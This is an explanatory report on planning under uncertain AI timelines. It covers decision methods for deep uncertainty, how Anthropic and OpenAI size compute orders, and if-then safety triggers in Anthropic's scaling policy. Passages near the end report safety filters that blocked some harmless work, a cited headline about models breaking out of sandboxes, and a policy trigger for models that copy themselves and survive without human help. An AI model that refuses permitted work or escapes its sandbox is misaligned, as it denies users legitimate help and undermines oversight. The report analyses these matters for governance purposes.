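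Waiting for a forecast can make preparations late. Suppose the 80% signal arrives a year from now, and waiting for it makes preparations late in half of the cases where AI arrives early. Waiting for the signal and then acting on it has an expected loss of 12.8, which is worse than preparing today without it. Waiting may also not reduce the uncertainty much. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would narrow its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. It replied that more data should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow, especially if the new data pointed to later dates, because the probability would then spread over more years.

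These calculations also show that timeline forecasts matter for timeline-contingent actions, which make sense only if AI arrives within a certain range of dates. A robust action is worth taking across all the dates the planner considers plausible, so a new forecast within that range doesn't affect whether to take it. Sarma and colleagues give two examples of contingent actions: strict near-term safety requirements, which assume early arrival, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs, which assumes late arrival. They think forecasting is still worthwhile for a planner who mostly takes robust actions, because it helps the planner tell the two kinds of action apart and know when to reconsider the contingent ones.

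### Planning without a trusted forecast

Most of these calculations need a probability, and a planner may not have one they can trust. In November, the forecasters who moved to earlier dates gave METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress as their biggest single reason. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so an official can't check it, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, Naam reads the data from inside OpenAI as evidence of slower progress.

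Specialists call this situation deep uncertainty, meaning that the people involved in a decision don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to use or how to value the results. The methods for dealing with it come largely from climate, water and transport planning. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (2019), a handbook edited by Vincent Marchau and three colleagues, collects the main ones. Writers on AI policy have begun to draw on it, for example in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026).

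Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with candidate plans and looks for the conditions in which each one fails, rather than starting with an agreed forecast and looking for the best plan. Analysts build a computer model that connects the uncertain factors, the available actions and the outcomes people care about. They run every plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, then look for what the failures have in common. This often suggests a better plan, which they test in the same way. They consider probabilities last, asking how likely the bad conditions would have to be for a different plan to become preferable.

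The agency deciding whether to build a testing laboratory can again serve as an example, with three plans and three futures so that it can be worked through by hand. The agency could also start with a small testing team in rented rooms and build only when there are warning signs. The costs are again invented, and they include any damage from dangerous systems that nobody tested properly.

| Plan | Systems appear in 2028 | In 2031, after warning signs | In 2045 | Largest regret |
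|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 60 | 10 | 25 | 36 |
| Wait | 50 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| Small team now, build on warning | 24 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

The small team is the best plan only if the systems appear in 2028, but it is never far from the best. Building now is the cheapest plan if they appear in 2031, by 4. It is far more expensive than the small team if they appear in 2028, because the laboratory would open too late, or in 2045, because of the years of upkeep. Even if the agency rules out 2028, building now has a lower expected cost than the small team only if the chance of the 2031 case is above about 81%. Almost nobody is that sure, so the officials can reject building now without agreeing on a forecast.

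The analysts would then examine the small team's weak point, its dependence on warning. If the systems appeared in 2031 without warning, the team would be on its own and the cost would be 24 instead of 14. Building now would then be better if the chance of a 2031 arrival were above about 55%, and some people might well believe it is that high. The agency would learn to worry less about the date and more about whether it would see the systems coming.

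Info-gap theory, developed by Yakov Ben-Haim, measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan stops being good enough. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (Pei, 2026) cites it along with robust decision making. In the earlier case of the agency with a 30% chance of early arrival, preparing has the lower expected loss until the true chance falls below 20%, or until the damage from being unprepared falls from 50 to about 33. If the officials can't say whether the damage would be 30 or 100, that range includes 33, so they should work on the damage estimate before they buy another timeline forecast.

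In an adaptive plan, the planners choose what to do now, list the developments that would make it inadequate, and prepare responses and the triggers for starting them. Dutch water planners, for example, work out the conditions under which each measure stops being enough. A dyke may be high enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, whether that takes thirty years or eighty. They then map the measures they could switch to at that point. The same approach suits AI. Human inspectors may be able to check a company's code until AI systems write more of it than the inspectors can read. The plan can refer to that volume of code, so the planners don't have to guess the year.

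*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that regulators be able to act early and scale up, and that their rules respond quickly to changing conditions. But an agency can scale up quickly only if it already has the staff, money and legal powers.

None of these methods is always better than working with expected costs. Lempert and Myles Collins compared the approaches in 2007, using a simple model of a town that gains from letting pollution into a lake but could ruin the lake by crossing an unknown threshold. Robust approaches did better when the uncertainty was deep enough and there were enough different options. The second condition matters for AI planning. In the laboratory example, adding the small team as an option helped more than the calculations did, because neither "build now" nor "wait" was robust.

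Planners also have to choose which futures to test, and the number of possible futures grows very fast with each uncertain feature. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, describes a study of European competition law with five uncertain features, such as the speed of AI development and the number of leading developers. These could combine in 486 ways, so the researchers examined the features one at a time. Another study had 14 features and more than 15 million combinations.

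Taking features separately misses how they interact. Early arrival might be welcome if making AI safe turns out to be easy, but it could be a disaster if that turns out to be hard. The larger study used a survey of experts to find four clusters of plausible combinations, but this brings back the expert forecasts that planners had hoped to do without. Convergence Analysis more modestly proposes testing plans against scenarios first, finding where the best plan changes, and then commissioning forecasts on that point.

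### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord takes a position between trusting one forecast and giving up on probabilities. In his Forethought essay, he argues that most people should hold broad timelines, with substantial probability spread over several decades, rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people from different fields disagree widely, so anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that most of the others see things less clearly. The other is that the forecasters' own distributions are broad, as Kokotajlo's is.

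The argument is strongest against someone who has picked a side. It is weaker as a method for combining forecasts, because the forecasts don't all use the same evidence. Ord suggests that blending the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil is a reasonable option, but that blend gives considerable weight to opinions formed before most of the relevant data existed. After the November revisions, a planner should probably keep a wide range of dates but shift much of the probability to earlier ones.

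A wide range doesn't entitle officials to pick whichever date they like. Ord compares an official who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Officials also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because it will probably last until the events arrive, when only crude responses are left.

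Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to prepare more for early arrival, and to give it somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least ready then. But he suspects that many people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival instead of only hedging against it.

Ord gives the example of a book, which he estimates takes about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at about 1 in 5. If the book would be worthless after that, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be, so it only needs to be 1.25 times as valuable as the best quick project to remain the better choice.

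That conclusion depends on whose forecast one uses. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, which Ord also quotes, a book begun in early 2026 has less than an even chance of being finished in time, so it would have to be more than twice as valuable as the quick project to be the better choice. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a forecast between these two. It puts the chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge work at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. On that forecast, a five-year project begun at the end of 2026 would have a 25% to 50% chance of finishing too late.

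Ord thinks long projects are often still worth choosing after the discount, because a person's best option is commonly several times better than the next one. But AI safety and governance get less attention now than they probably will later, so work done now counts for more, which also weighs against long projects. Overall, he guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time. He gives no calculation for this personal estimate, but it does rule out the common shortcut of dropping anything that takes longer than a few years.

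The later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble the one the plan was made for. Ord points out that by 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, today's leading AI companies may have failed, China may have caught up in chips, and unemployment could have changed what voters want from AI policy. A plan that depends on the goodwill of a particular president or company could be finished on time and still be useless. A planner who takes late dates seriously should therefore prefer work that would survive a change of government and avoid public claims that will look foolish if AI has not arrived by the end of 2027.

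thezvi applies much the same test from a position closer to the early forecasts. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, and so is one that fails without a fallback if the crucial events come later. The blogger has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time. It is possible, then, for no available plan to pass the test, and in that case trying to delay the date becomes one of the options to compare.

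### Whether preparing too little is worse than preparing too much

People who favour acting on early dates often argue that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Sarma and colleagues set out the argument. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may regulate in a panic. If it arrives in 2050 after preparations in the 2020s, the main loss seems to be that the country paid for testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring earlier than necessary, and these are useful anyway.

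This is the comparison of 50 with 10 from the invented case, and it leaves out the probability. It also tends to understate the 10. Sarma and colleagues list the harms that are hard to see: rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, barriers to open-source development that concentrate power in a few laboratories, limits on using AI to defend against attacks, and research that nobody begins. Money spent on preparation also can't be spent on anything else. In the invented case, preparing prevents an expected loss of 15. If the same money would prevent a loss of 20 in the hospitals, the agency should spend it there.

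Their other objection is that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending, since there is always another precaution that might prevent a catastrophe. Suppose that being unprepared would cost 5,000 and the chance of early arrival is still 30%. A further precaution costing 10 is worth buying if it prevents 1% of the damage, because it saves an average of 0.3 × 5,000 × 0.01, or 15. If it prevents only 0.1%, it saves 1.5 and isn't worth buying. Hardly anybody can tell a 1% precaution from a 0.1% one in advance, so an official who looks only at the size of the catastrophe will approve both.

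*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) considers the most extreme case, a treaty under which governments would stop work that brings superintelligence closer. The consequence of wrongly refusing to sign is human extinction, while a country that wrongly signs gives up economic, medical and military benefits and may fall behind others that stay out or cheat. Choosing between these risks requires a forecast of how much the treaty would lower the risk of extinction, which can't be inferred from how bad extinction would be. If enough countries ignored the treaty, signing wouldn't prevent extinction, so the possibility of extinction doesn't settle the question by itself.

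Sarma and colleagues recommend looking for actions that have value across many scenarios instead of choosing between short and long timelines. For security, however, they want governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do much more harm than building test facilities too soon. They defend spending on forecasting in the same way. Both claims are plausible, but a government can't use them to decide how much to spend without figures for the losses on either side. The reasoning is sound when a preparation has limited downsides, is likely to work and can be ready in time. A testing laboratory may well meet those conditions, but an open-ended restriction on research doesn't meet the first.

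Planners can avoid some of the dispute by splitting an action into parts. Sarma and colleagues note that unemployment insurance and retraining schemes for displaced workers need years of legislative and administrative work before they can pay anybody. A government could pass the laws and set up the offices now, and delay the large payments until people start losing their jobs.

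## How developers decide how much computing capacity to buy

An AI company has to order computing capacity long before it knows how many customers will want it. Data centres take one to two years to build, so companies had to order most of their capacity for 2027 using forecasts from 2025 and 2026. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained his reasoning in several interviews and the company had to describe its contracts when it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

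### From a capability forecast to an order

The buyer first estimates when AI will reach some level of ability, then how long customers will take to adopt it, how much they will pay, and how much compute it takes to serve them. An error in any of these estimates carries through to the amount of compute ordered.

Amodei is confident about the first step. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a 90% chance that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", roughly AI with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners. He also had a hunch, held at about 50%, that it would take only one to two years. He was much less sure how soon trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He said it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubted it would take that long.

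The capability forecast did not settle how much computing capacity to order, because the timing of revenue also depended on how quickly customers adopted the technology. If the technology takes one to two years and adoption takes another one to five, the revenue arrives two to seven years after the forecast. A perfect capability forecast would remove only one year of that five-year spread. Anthropic would have gained more from knowing how quickly lawyers and security teams at banks and drug companies would approve new software.

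Amodei used Anthropic's own growth to illustrate the danger of buying too much compute. The company's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year and stood near $10 billion at the start of 2026. Two more years at that rate would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, so the company could order $1 trillion of compute a year from then on, or $5 trillion over five years. Amodei said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

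An error of 20% is small for this forecast. Revenue would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027 if it grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, and only $100 billion if the tenfold growth came a year late. But the example leaves less room for error than the real business does, because the imaginary company plans to spend all its revenue on compute. In another simplified case from the same interview, a company pays $100 billion for compute, uses half of it to serve customers and earns $150 billion. Its revenue could fall by a third before it lost money on compute.

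Patel argued that a company that owned a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers, because it could put them to work on AI research or have them start businesses. Amodei replied that research has diminishing returns once a company spends tens of billions a year on it, and that nobody could manufacture $10 trillion of compute by 2027. He also pointed out that the industry was building at about the rate his forecast implied. It was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026 and roughly tripling that each year, which would cost several trillion dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. His caution was about how much one company could safely promise to pay. Still, Patel's objection identified the weak point in the $800 billion example, which is that it treats compute without customers as worthless.

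The last step, estimating compute from revenue, is also uncertain. Anthropic took in $0.40 of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, revenue rose 14-fold and spending on compute rose less than fourfold. A planner who forecast revenue correctly but assumed a fixed ratio of revenue to compute spending could have ordered far too much compute.

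### How much to order when demand is uncertain

Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning* reports that Anthropic chief Dario Amodei said at the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2025 that he didn't know whether the company would reach $20 billion or $50 billion the next year. He called this spread a "cone of uncertainty". He said he planned on the lower end of expectations, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*.

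A standard result in operations research shows when the lower end is the right choice. It takes its name, the newsvendor rule, from a newspaper seller who has to buy the day's copies in the morning. Let Cu be the loss for each unit the buyer is short, and Co the loss for each unit that sits idle. The buyer should order up to this percentile of the demand forecast:

Cu ÷ (Cu + Co)

Buying an extra unit of capacity avoids a loss of Cu if demand is high enough to use it, but loses the buyer Co if it isn't. The first units are almost sure to be used, and each later one is less likely to be. The buyer should stop when the chance that the next unit will be needed, multiplied by Cu, has fallen to the chance that it will sit idle, multiplied by Co.

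To apply the rule to Amodei's range, we can measure capacity by the revenue it can support and treat every figure from $20 billion to $50 billion as equally likely. We also assume, using invented figures, that each dollar of demand Anthropic can't serve costs it $0.50 in lost profit and each dollar of idle capacity costs it $1. The percentile is then 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or one-third. A third of the way from $20 billion to $50 billion is $30 billion, so the company should order enough capacity to support $30 billion in revenue. At that point, there is a two-thirds chance that the next unit will be needed and a one-third chance that it won't, so the expected loss is the same whether or not the company orders it.

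This order is below the middle of the range and leaves the company short of capacity two times out of three, so a shortage alone does not show that the buyer planned badly.

The rule minimises the average loss, but a company that goes bankrupt in a bad year has no later good years to offset that loss. Suppose the company can survive at most $5 billion of idle capacity.

| Order, in billions of dollars of revenue | Chance of a shortage | Average loss, in billions | Chance of bankruptcy |
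|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 7.5 | 0% |
| 26.5 | 78% | 5.3 | 5% |
| 30 | 67% | 5.0 | 17% |
| 35 | 50% | 5.6 | 33% |
| 50 | 0% | 15.0 | 83% |

With a $30 billion order, the company fails if demand is below $25 billion, which happens one time in six. If its directors will accept no more than a 5% chance of failure, they have to cut the order to $26.5 billion. The smaller order raises the average loss by only about $0.3 billion, because the average loss changes slowly near its lowest point.

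A larger reserve would let the directors order more. If the company could survive $8.5 billion of idle capacity, an order for $30 billion would carry a 5% chance of failure, and the directors could go back to that order. Amodei gave this reason for raising money in June 2026, when he called it the buffer against the cone of uncertainty. Larger reserves also help explain why the largest technology companies can order more freely. Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*), and it has shops and an ordinary cloud business to pay the bills if demand for AI disappoints.

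Patel's objection changes the order by lowering Co. If a company can use spare capacity for research worth half of what the capacity cost, Co falls from $1 to $0.50, the percentile rises to one-half and the order rises to $35 billion, at least when bankruptcy isn't a concern. Anthropic does use much of its spare capacity for research. Serving customers used at most 27% of its spending on compute in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. But research doesn't bring in cash in time to pay the supplier's next invoice, so it reduces the risk of bankruptcy less than it reduces the average loss.

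### Demand in 2026

At Anthropic's developer conference in May, Amodei said the company had tried to plan for tenfold annual growth but had seen 80-fold growth, and "that is the reason we have had difficulties with compute" (quoted in VentureBeat). He explained the 80-fold figure in June in a Bloomberg interview, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter, and tripling every quarter for a year would multiply it by 81.

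The accounts show somewhat slower growth. Judging by the half-year and annual totals in its filings, Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.3-fold, from about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That is roughly 30-fold annualised. Amodei was probably comparing run rates, which scale the latest month or so of revenue up to a full year. The run rate was $9 billion to $10 billion at the end of 2025 and later reached $30 billion, according to VentureBeat. By either measure, annualised growth was far above tenfold for a few months. Quarterly revenue rose about 2.4-fold in the second quarter but by a little under half in the third, when, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rivals' models had become more competitive.

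By April, the shortage had customers running into usage limits and outages, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports. Anthropic also restricted free use and raised some prices. In May it began renting capacity from a business rival, Elon Musk's SpaceX, and around the same time it lifted the peak-hour limits on its coding tool for some subscribers, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

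The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* reports that executives were already running out of computing power in late 2025, so the surge in early 2026 can't be the whole explanation.

Amodei's range for 2026 was too low. He probably meant the run rate at the end of the year, since the $8 billion to $10 billion he gave for 2025 fits the run rate and not the $4.6 billion that Anthropic booked that year. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls computing power deepest business dilemma* (Ghaffary and Forgash, 2026) reports that the run rate had reached $81 billion by 31 October 2026, up $10 billion in a month. Two more months of the same growth would bring it to about $100 billion, ten times its level at the start of the year. Booked revenue is closer to the range. It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion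 IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?*, and will be just over $50 billion for the year if the last quarter only matches the third.

The newsvendor rule can't correct a range that is too low. If Amodei had put the top at $100 billion, as another year of tenfold growth implied, the same assumptions would have given an order for about $47 billion instead of $30 billion. The larger order could not have helped much in 2026, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and had already ordered most of that year's supply when he gave the range. A higher range would have mattered more for the 2027 orders.

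Amodei denies that Anthropic bought too little computing capacity by any reasonable standard. He argues that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational, because a company that then grew only tenfold would have eight times the capacity it needed. That is true, but hardly anyone would have recommended planning for that much growth. The realistic alternative was to plan for the tenfold growth Anthropic had already seen three years in a row.

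It is unclear whether the company planned for that. In December 2025 Amodei gave a range that implied growth of roughly two- to sixfold, and said he was planning on the low side. In February he told Patel that the company had bought enough for strong growth but not for the full tenfold. In May and June he described the plan as tenfold. He may have been talking about orders placed at different times, or about compute in one case and revenue in another. Without a dated record of each forecast and its matching order, outsiders can't tell how much of the shortage came from a bad forecast and how much from a deliberate choice to order less than forecast.

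### How Anthropic changed its buying

Anthropic then signed contracts quickly. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. By November its commitments and leases totaled $900.9 billion, mostly for compute, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. The terms vary widely, and Tom's Hardware lists them from the company's October filing.

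| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion in rent | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Yes, on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, and it pays only for capacity it has received |

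The SpaceX contract costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. After the initial periods, Anthropic can cancel with three months' notice, so if demand collapsed it would owe about $9 billion more rather than the full $120.5 billion. In the newsvendor rule, this option lowers Co, the cost of buying too much, and so justifies a larger order. However, SpaceX can cancel on the same notice, so Anthropic could lose the capacity when it needs it most.

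Other changes shorten the lead time. Anthropic now helps design data centres that other companies build, and it buys chips and cooling equipment itself so that the builders can install them sooner. It used to look for very large sites but now considers ones as small as 50 megawatts, because they can start running earlier. It has also signed with former cryptocurrency miners, who already have land and power. If capacity takes one year to arrive instead of two, the buyer can wait another year before estimating demand. The builders still face delays. One of them, TeraWulf, had to compete for electricians with a football stadium in upstate New York and brought in workers from elsewhere at extra cost.

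Anthropic rents compute on short contracts to meet sudden surges in demand, usually at a higher cost per unit. Being able to rent quickly lowers Cu, because a company then loses less when its long-term order is too small. If Cu fell from $0.50 to $0.25 in the worked example, the order would drop to $26 billion. Amodei said in June that finding extra capacity might take only a month or two. Relying on that is risky, because if demand surged across the industry, every company would be looking for spare capacity at once.

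Anthropic also built up its reserves, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale and a linked private placement were due to bring in another $104.8 billion. According to the research institute Epoch AI, two suppliers, Broadcom and Google, have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses on some projects if Anthropic or its data-centre partner Fluidstack stops paying.

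These commitments are enormous, but they are much less dangerous than the order in Amodei's $1 trillion example. About $71 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, which is less than the October revenue run rate. About half of the total falls due by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is a little over $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to rise by roughly a third from its October level to cover these payments alone. The company forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026). Anthropic could miss that forecast by a wide margin and still pay for its compute, but it might not be able to if revenue fell for several years.

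There is much less evidence that Anthropic changed how it forecasts demand. In November, Amodei still called the need to estimate demand a year or two ahead the company's deepest business dilemma, and the remedies he listed were strong margins and cash. The known changes make a wrong forecast less costly, which may be a better investment than improving the forecasts if demand is as hard to predict as he thinks.

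### OpenAI's larger commitments

OpenAI committed earlier than Anthropic and on a larger scale. During 2025 it announced partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD for more than 30 gigawatts of capacity, while Anthropic reportedly planned at least ten gigawatts over the next few years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. In a November 2025 post on X, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annual revenue to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He thought having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk than having too much, since OpenAI was already limiting its products for lack of it.

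Deciding how much capacity to buy takes both a forecast of demand and a judgement about losses. A company that loses twice as much from a unit it lacks as from one that sits idle should buy enough to meet demand up to the 67th percentile of its forecast. On Amodei's range, that would be $40 billion instead of $30 billion.

Amodei told Patel that some competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He named none, though The Decoder took the remark as a likely reference to OpenAI. The remark is a rival's impression and is weak evidence of how OpenAI plans. The 2025 accounts don't show that OpenAI spent more recklessly than Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in which Cape Fear Advisors summarises press reports, gives OpenAI's costs as $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar earned. Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure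 Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that Anthropic lost about $8 billion from operations on revenue of $4.6 billion, which means it spent about $2.70 for every dollar earned.

The two companies' totals also aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's $900.9 billion comes from a prospectus and includes payments as late as 2045. OpenAI's $1.4 trillion comes from chief executive Sam Altman's summary of deals covering eight years, and an announced partnership may be much less binding than a signed minimum purchase. OpenAI has filed confidentially for its own share sale, but Altman has ruled one out for 2026. Until OpenAI publishes its contracts, outsiders can't tell whether its larger order reflects a higher forecast, a greater fear of running short of capacity, or contracts that are easier to exit.

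## How plans set triggers for action in advance

Like data centres, safety measures can take a year or more to build, and a developer needs them before its models become dangerous. An adaptive plan starts the work at a trigger rather than on a fixed date. A trigger is an observable result that sets off a response or a review of the plan. A promise to act on a trigger is called an if-then commitment. The developer commits to taking a specified measure if a model reaches a specified level of ability.

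Planners who use triggers still need forecasts, because how early the response must start depends on how fast the AI is improving.

### Where to place a trigger

To set a trigger, the planner needs an indicator that somebody can measure repeatedly, a danger level for that indicator, a response, and the response's lead time. In an invented example, a developer worries that criminals will steal a model that can carry out a month-long hacking project by itself. The indicator is the model's time horizon on hacking tasks, and the danger level is 160 hours, about a month of work. The response is to rebuild the company's security, which takes 12 months.

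If the time horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The developer wants it to reach the danger level no sooner than L months after the trigger, where L is the lead time. At the latest acceptable trigger, trigger × 2^(L/d) equals the danger level, so:

trigger = danger level × 2^(−L/d)

With a doubling time of 4 months, three doublings fit into the 12 months, so the trigger is one-eighth of the danger level, or 20 hours. With a doubling time of 7 months, the trigger is about 30% of the danger level, or 49 hours. Either way, the company has to start an expensive project while the model is still far from dangerous.

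L must include the time before anyone notices that the model has crossed the trigger. If the developer tests every six months, the model could cross it just after a test, and nobody would notice for almost six months. That makes L 18 months and, with a 4-month doubling time, lowers the trigger from 20 hours to 7. Testing every three months would allow a trigger of 12 hours. Weak tests have a similar effect. If they reveal only half of what the model can do, the developer loses one doubling, or four months.

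### When the growth rate is wrong

An error in the doubling time makes the response early or late by a predictable amount. If the developer assumes 7 months and the true figure is 4, the model's time horizon grows from 49 hours to 160 in 6.9 months. The security project finishes 5.1 months late, when the time horizon is about 390 hours.

| Assumed doubling time | True doubling time | Trigger, as a share of the danger level | Time from trigger to danger | A 12-month response is |
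|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 30% | 6.9 months | 5.1 months late |
| 5.5 months | 4 months | 22% | 8.7 months | 3.3 months late |
| 4 months | 4 months | 12.5% | 12 months | on time |
| 4 months | 7 months | 12.5% | 21 months | 9 months early |

The delay is L × (1 − true doubling time ÷ assumed doubling time), where L is the length of the project. The same error in the doubling time therefore delays longer projects more.

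The second row uses real estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his median estimate of the doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and that Lifland had cut his to 4.5. Suppose our developer made the same revision as Kokotajlo when its model was at 20% of the danger level. The model had not quite reached the trigger under the old estimate, but under the new one it had passed it 2.7 months earlier. Even if the developer started its response at once, it would finish too late, so it would have to find a quicker response or slow the model's development.

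### What false alarms cost

The developer can guard against such errors by setting the trigger low enough for the fastest plausible growth. Suppose it thinks doubling times of 4 and 7 months are equally likely. With a trigger at 20 hours, the new security is ready on time if the doubling time is 4 months and nine months early if it is 7. With a trigger at 49 hours, the security is 5.1 months late if the doubling time is 4 months and on time if it is 7. The lower trigger has the smaller expected harm if a month of lateness does more than 1.75 times as much harm as a month of earliness.

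Early safeguards also inconvenience people who mean no harm. In 2026 Anthropic released its strongest models to the public under the name Fable, with filters that send risky biology and hacking requests to a weaker model. Vetted users get the same models with looser filters, under the name Mythos. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that the filters interrupted about 5% of ordinary requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August Anthropic had cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. In September the company kept a wide safety margin against hacking in Fable 5.1, accepting that the filters would stop some harmless work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 followed in November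 with about 55% fewer blocks overall, and that the company describes its safeguards as no weaker.

A developer can therefore start with crude safeguards and refine them, so a low trigger does less harm than complaints in the first weeks suggest. Mowshowitz also argues that the practical alternative to Fable with overeager filters was no Fable at all. But the research that the filters blocked in the meantime is still lost.

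### What Anthropic changed after using its triggers

Anthropic published its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. Earlier versions contained binding triggers. In 2025, the policy allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the danger thresholds or if stronger safeguards were already in place.

The first policy also called for tests every three months and a sixfold safety buffer, measured in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). The buffer was meant to serve the same purpose as the one-eighth in the hacking example. If effective compute grows ninefold per year, which Anthropic uses as an illustration of normal progress, a sixfold buffer lasts about ten months. If progress is twice as fast, so that effective compute grows 81-fold per year, the buffer lasts about five months.

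Neither rule lasted past the first year. Anthropic's public record of its changes (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review in which it admitted finishing one round of tests three days late. It lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced staff to rush. In one area its tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. The new policy asked for informal estimates instead. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, though Anthropic thought those tests were unlikely to have missed much.

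These changes were made because the staff could not run the policy as written, not because a model had turned out to be more dangerous than forecast. Rushed tests can miss abilities, so the longer interval may have been an improvement. But a developer that tests half as often has to set its triggers lower, and the review mentions no such adjustment.

Anthropic also decided that one trigger had been too sensitive. Its first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards. It turned the trigger into a checkpoint that prompts more testing and faster preparation. A strict rule would have produced a false alarm, at least in the judgement of the company that would have had to implement the safeguards.

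The largest change came in February 2026. Until then, Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its rivals did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do by itself from what the company thinks the whole industry should do, and does not promise unconditionally to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. It still commits to delaying development in some cases, for example if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That condition will be hard to meet, since Amodei thinks the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

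The policy replaced fixed lists of safeguards with a requirement to argue that the risk is contained. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis within 30 days if Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

### A trigger that includes a forecast

One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at double the previous rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Because expected progress counts, a forecast alone can meet the threshold.

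This definition was hard to settle. A clarification in April 2026 specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier to reach. Under a July decision, steady progress does not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

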